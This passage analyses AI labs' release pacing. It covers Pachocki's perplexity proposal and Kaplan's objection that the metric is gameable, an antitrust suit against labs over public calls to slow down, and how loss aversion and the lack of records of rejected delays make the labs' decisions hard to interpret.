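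All of this depends on how developers measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

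Kaplan's objection is stronger if developers are loss averse. Once they are all level on the measured ability, each can still fall behind on the unmeasured ones, so they will shift effort there. Competitors that aren't loss averse would do the same wherever customers pay for the unmeasured abilities. Publishing the figures also shows each company more precisely where it stands, which could lead managers who had only a vague idea before to judge themselves more against their rivals.

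### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

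Competition law generally lets a company slow down by itself but not agree with its rivals to do so. The threat of a lawsuit makes a joint delay riskier for an ordinary competitor. The threat is worse for a loss-averse developer, because slowing down alone, which remains clearly legal, leaves it behind. It also discourages a company from offering to wait if others wait. In some race models, a convincing commitment to go slowly makes rivals slow down too, but a conditional offer looks a lot like the agreement the subscribers allege.

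The lawsuit also makes Anthropic's delay harder to interpret. A company that slowed down because it expected others to follow would have a legal reason to describe its decision as unilateral. Amodei's use of that word therefore can't show that Anthropic ignored what its rivals were likely to do.

### Decisions that left no record

Six decisions by two companies are too few to estimate anything. The companies announced or confirmed the delays and pauses themselves, usually giving their reasons, while the shortened tests and the code red became known through leaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI may also have delayed or rushed models without outsiders knowing.

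The most useful cases are those where managers considered a delay and then went ahead with the release. Suppose one developer considers delaying ten releases and delays two, while another considers delaying two and delays both. Outsiders see two delays at each, although the first developer went ahead with eight releases it had considered delaying. If most of those eight came just after a rival had taken the lead, that would be evidence that the rival's position mattered, but no public record of such decisions exists.

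Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead has the same gap, because it covers only the occasions when Anthropic chose caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

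The embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Their job at Anthropic is to check that the company follows its safety practices, and access like an employee's might also let them observe release meetings. Each time someone proposed a delay, they could record what the company believed about its rivals, how much safety work remained and what the company decided. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such a log would help verify the pacing and give researchers examples of delays that were proposed but rejected, which they need to test for loss aversion.
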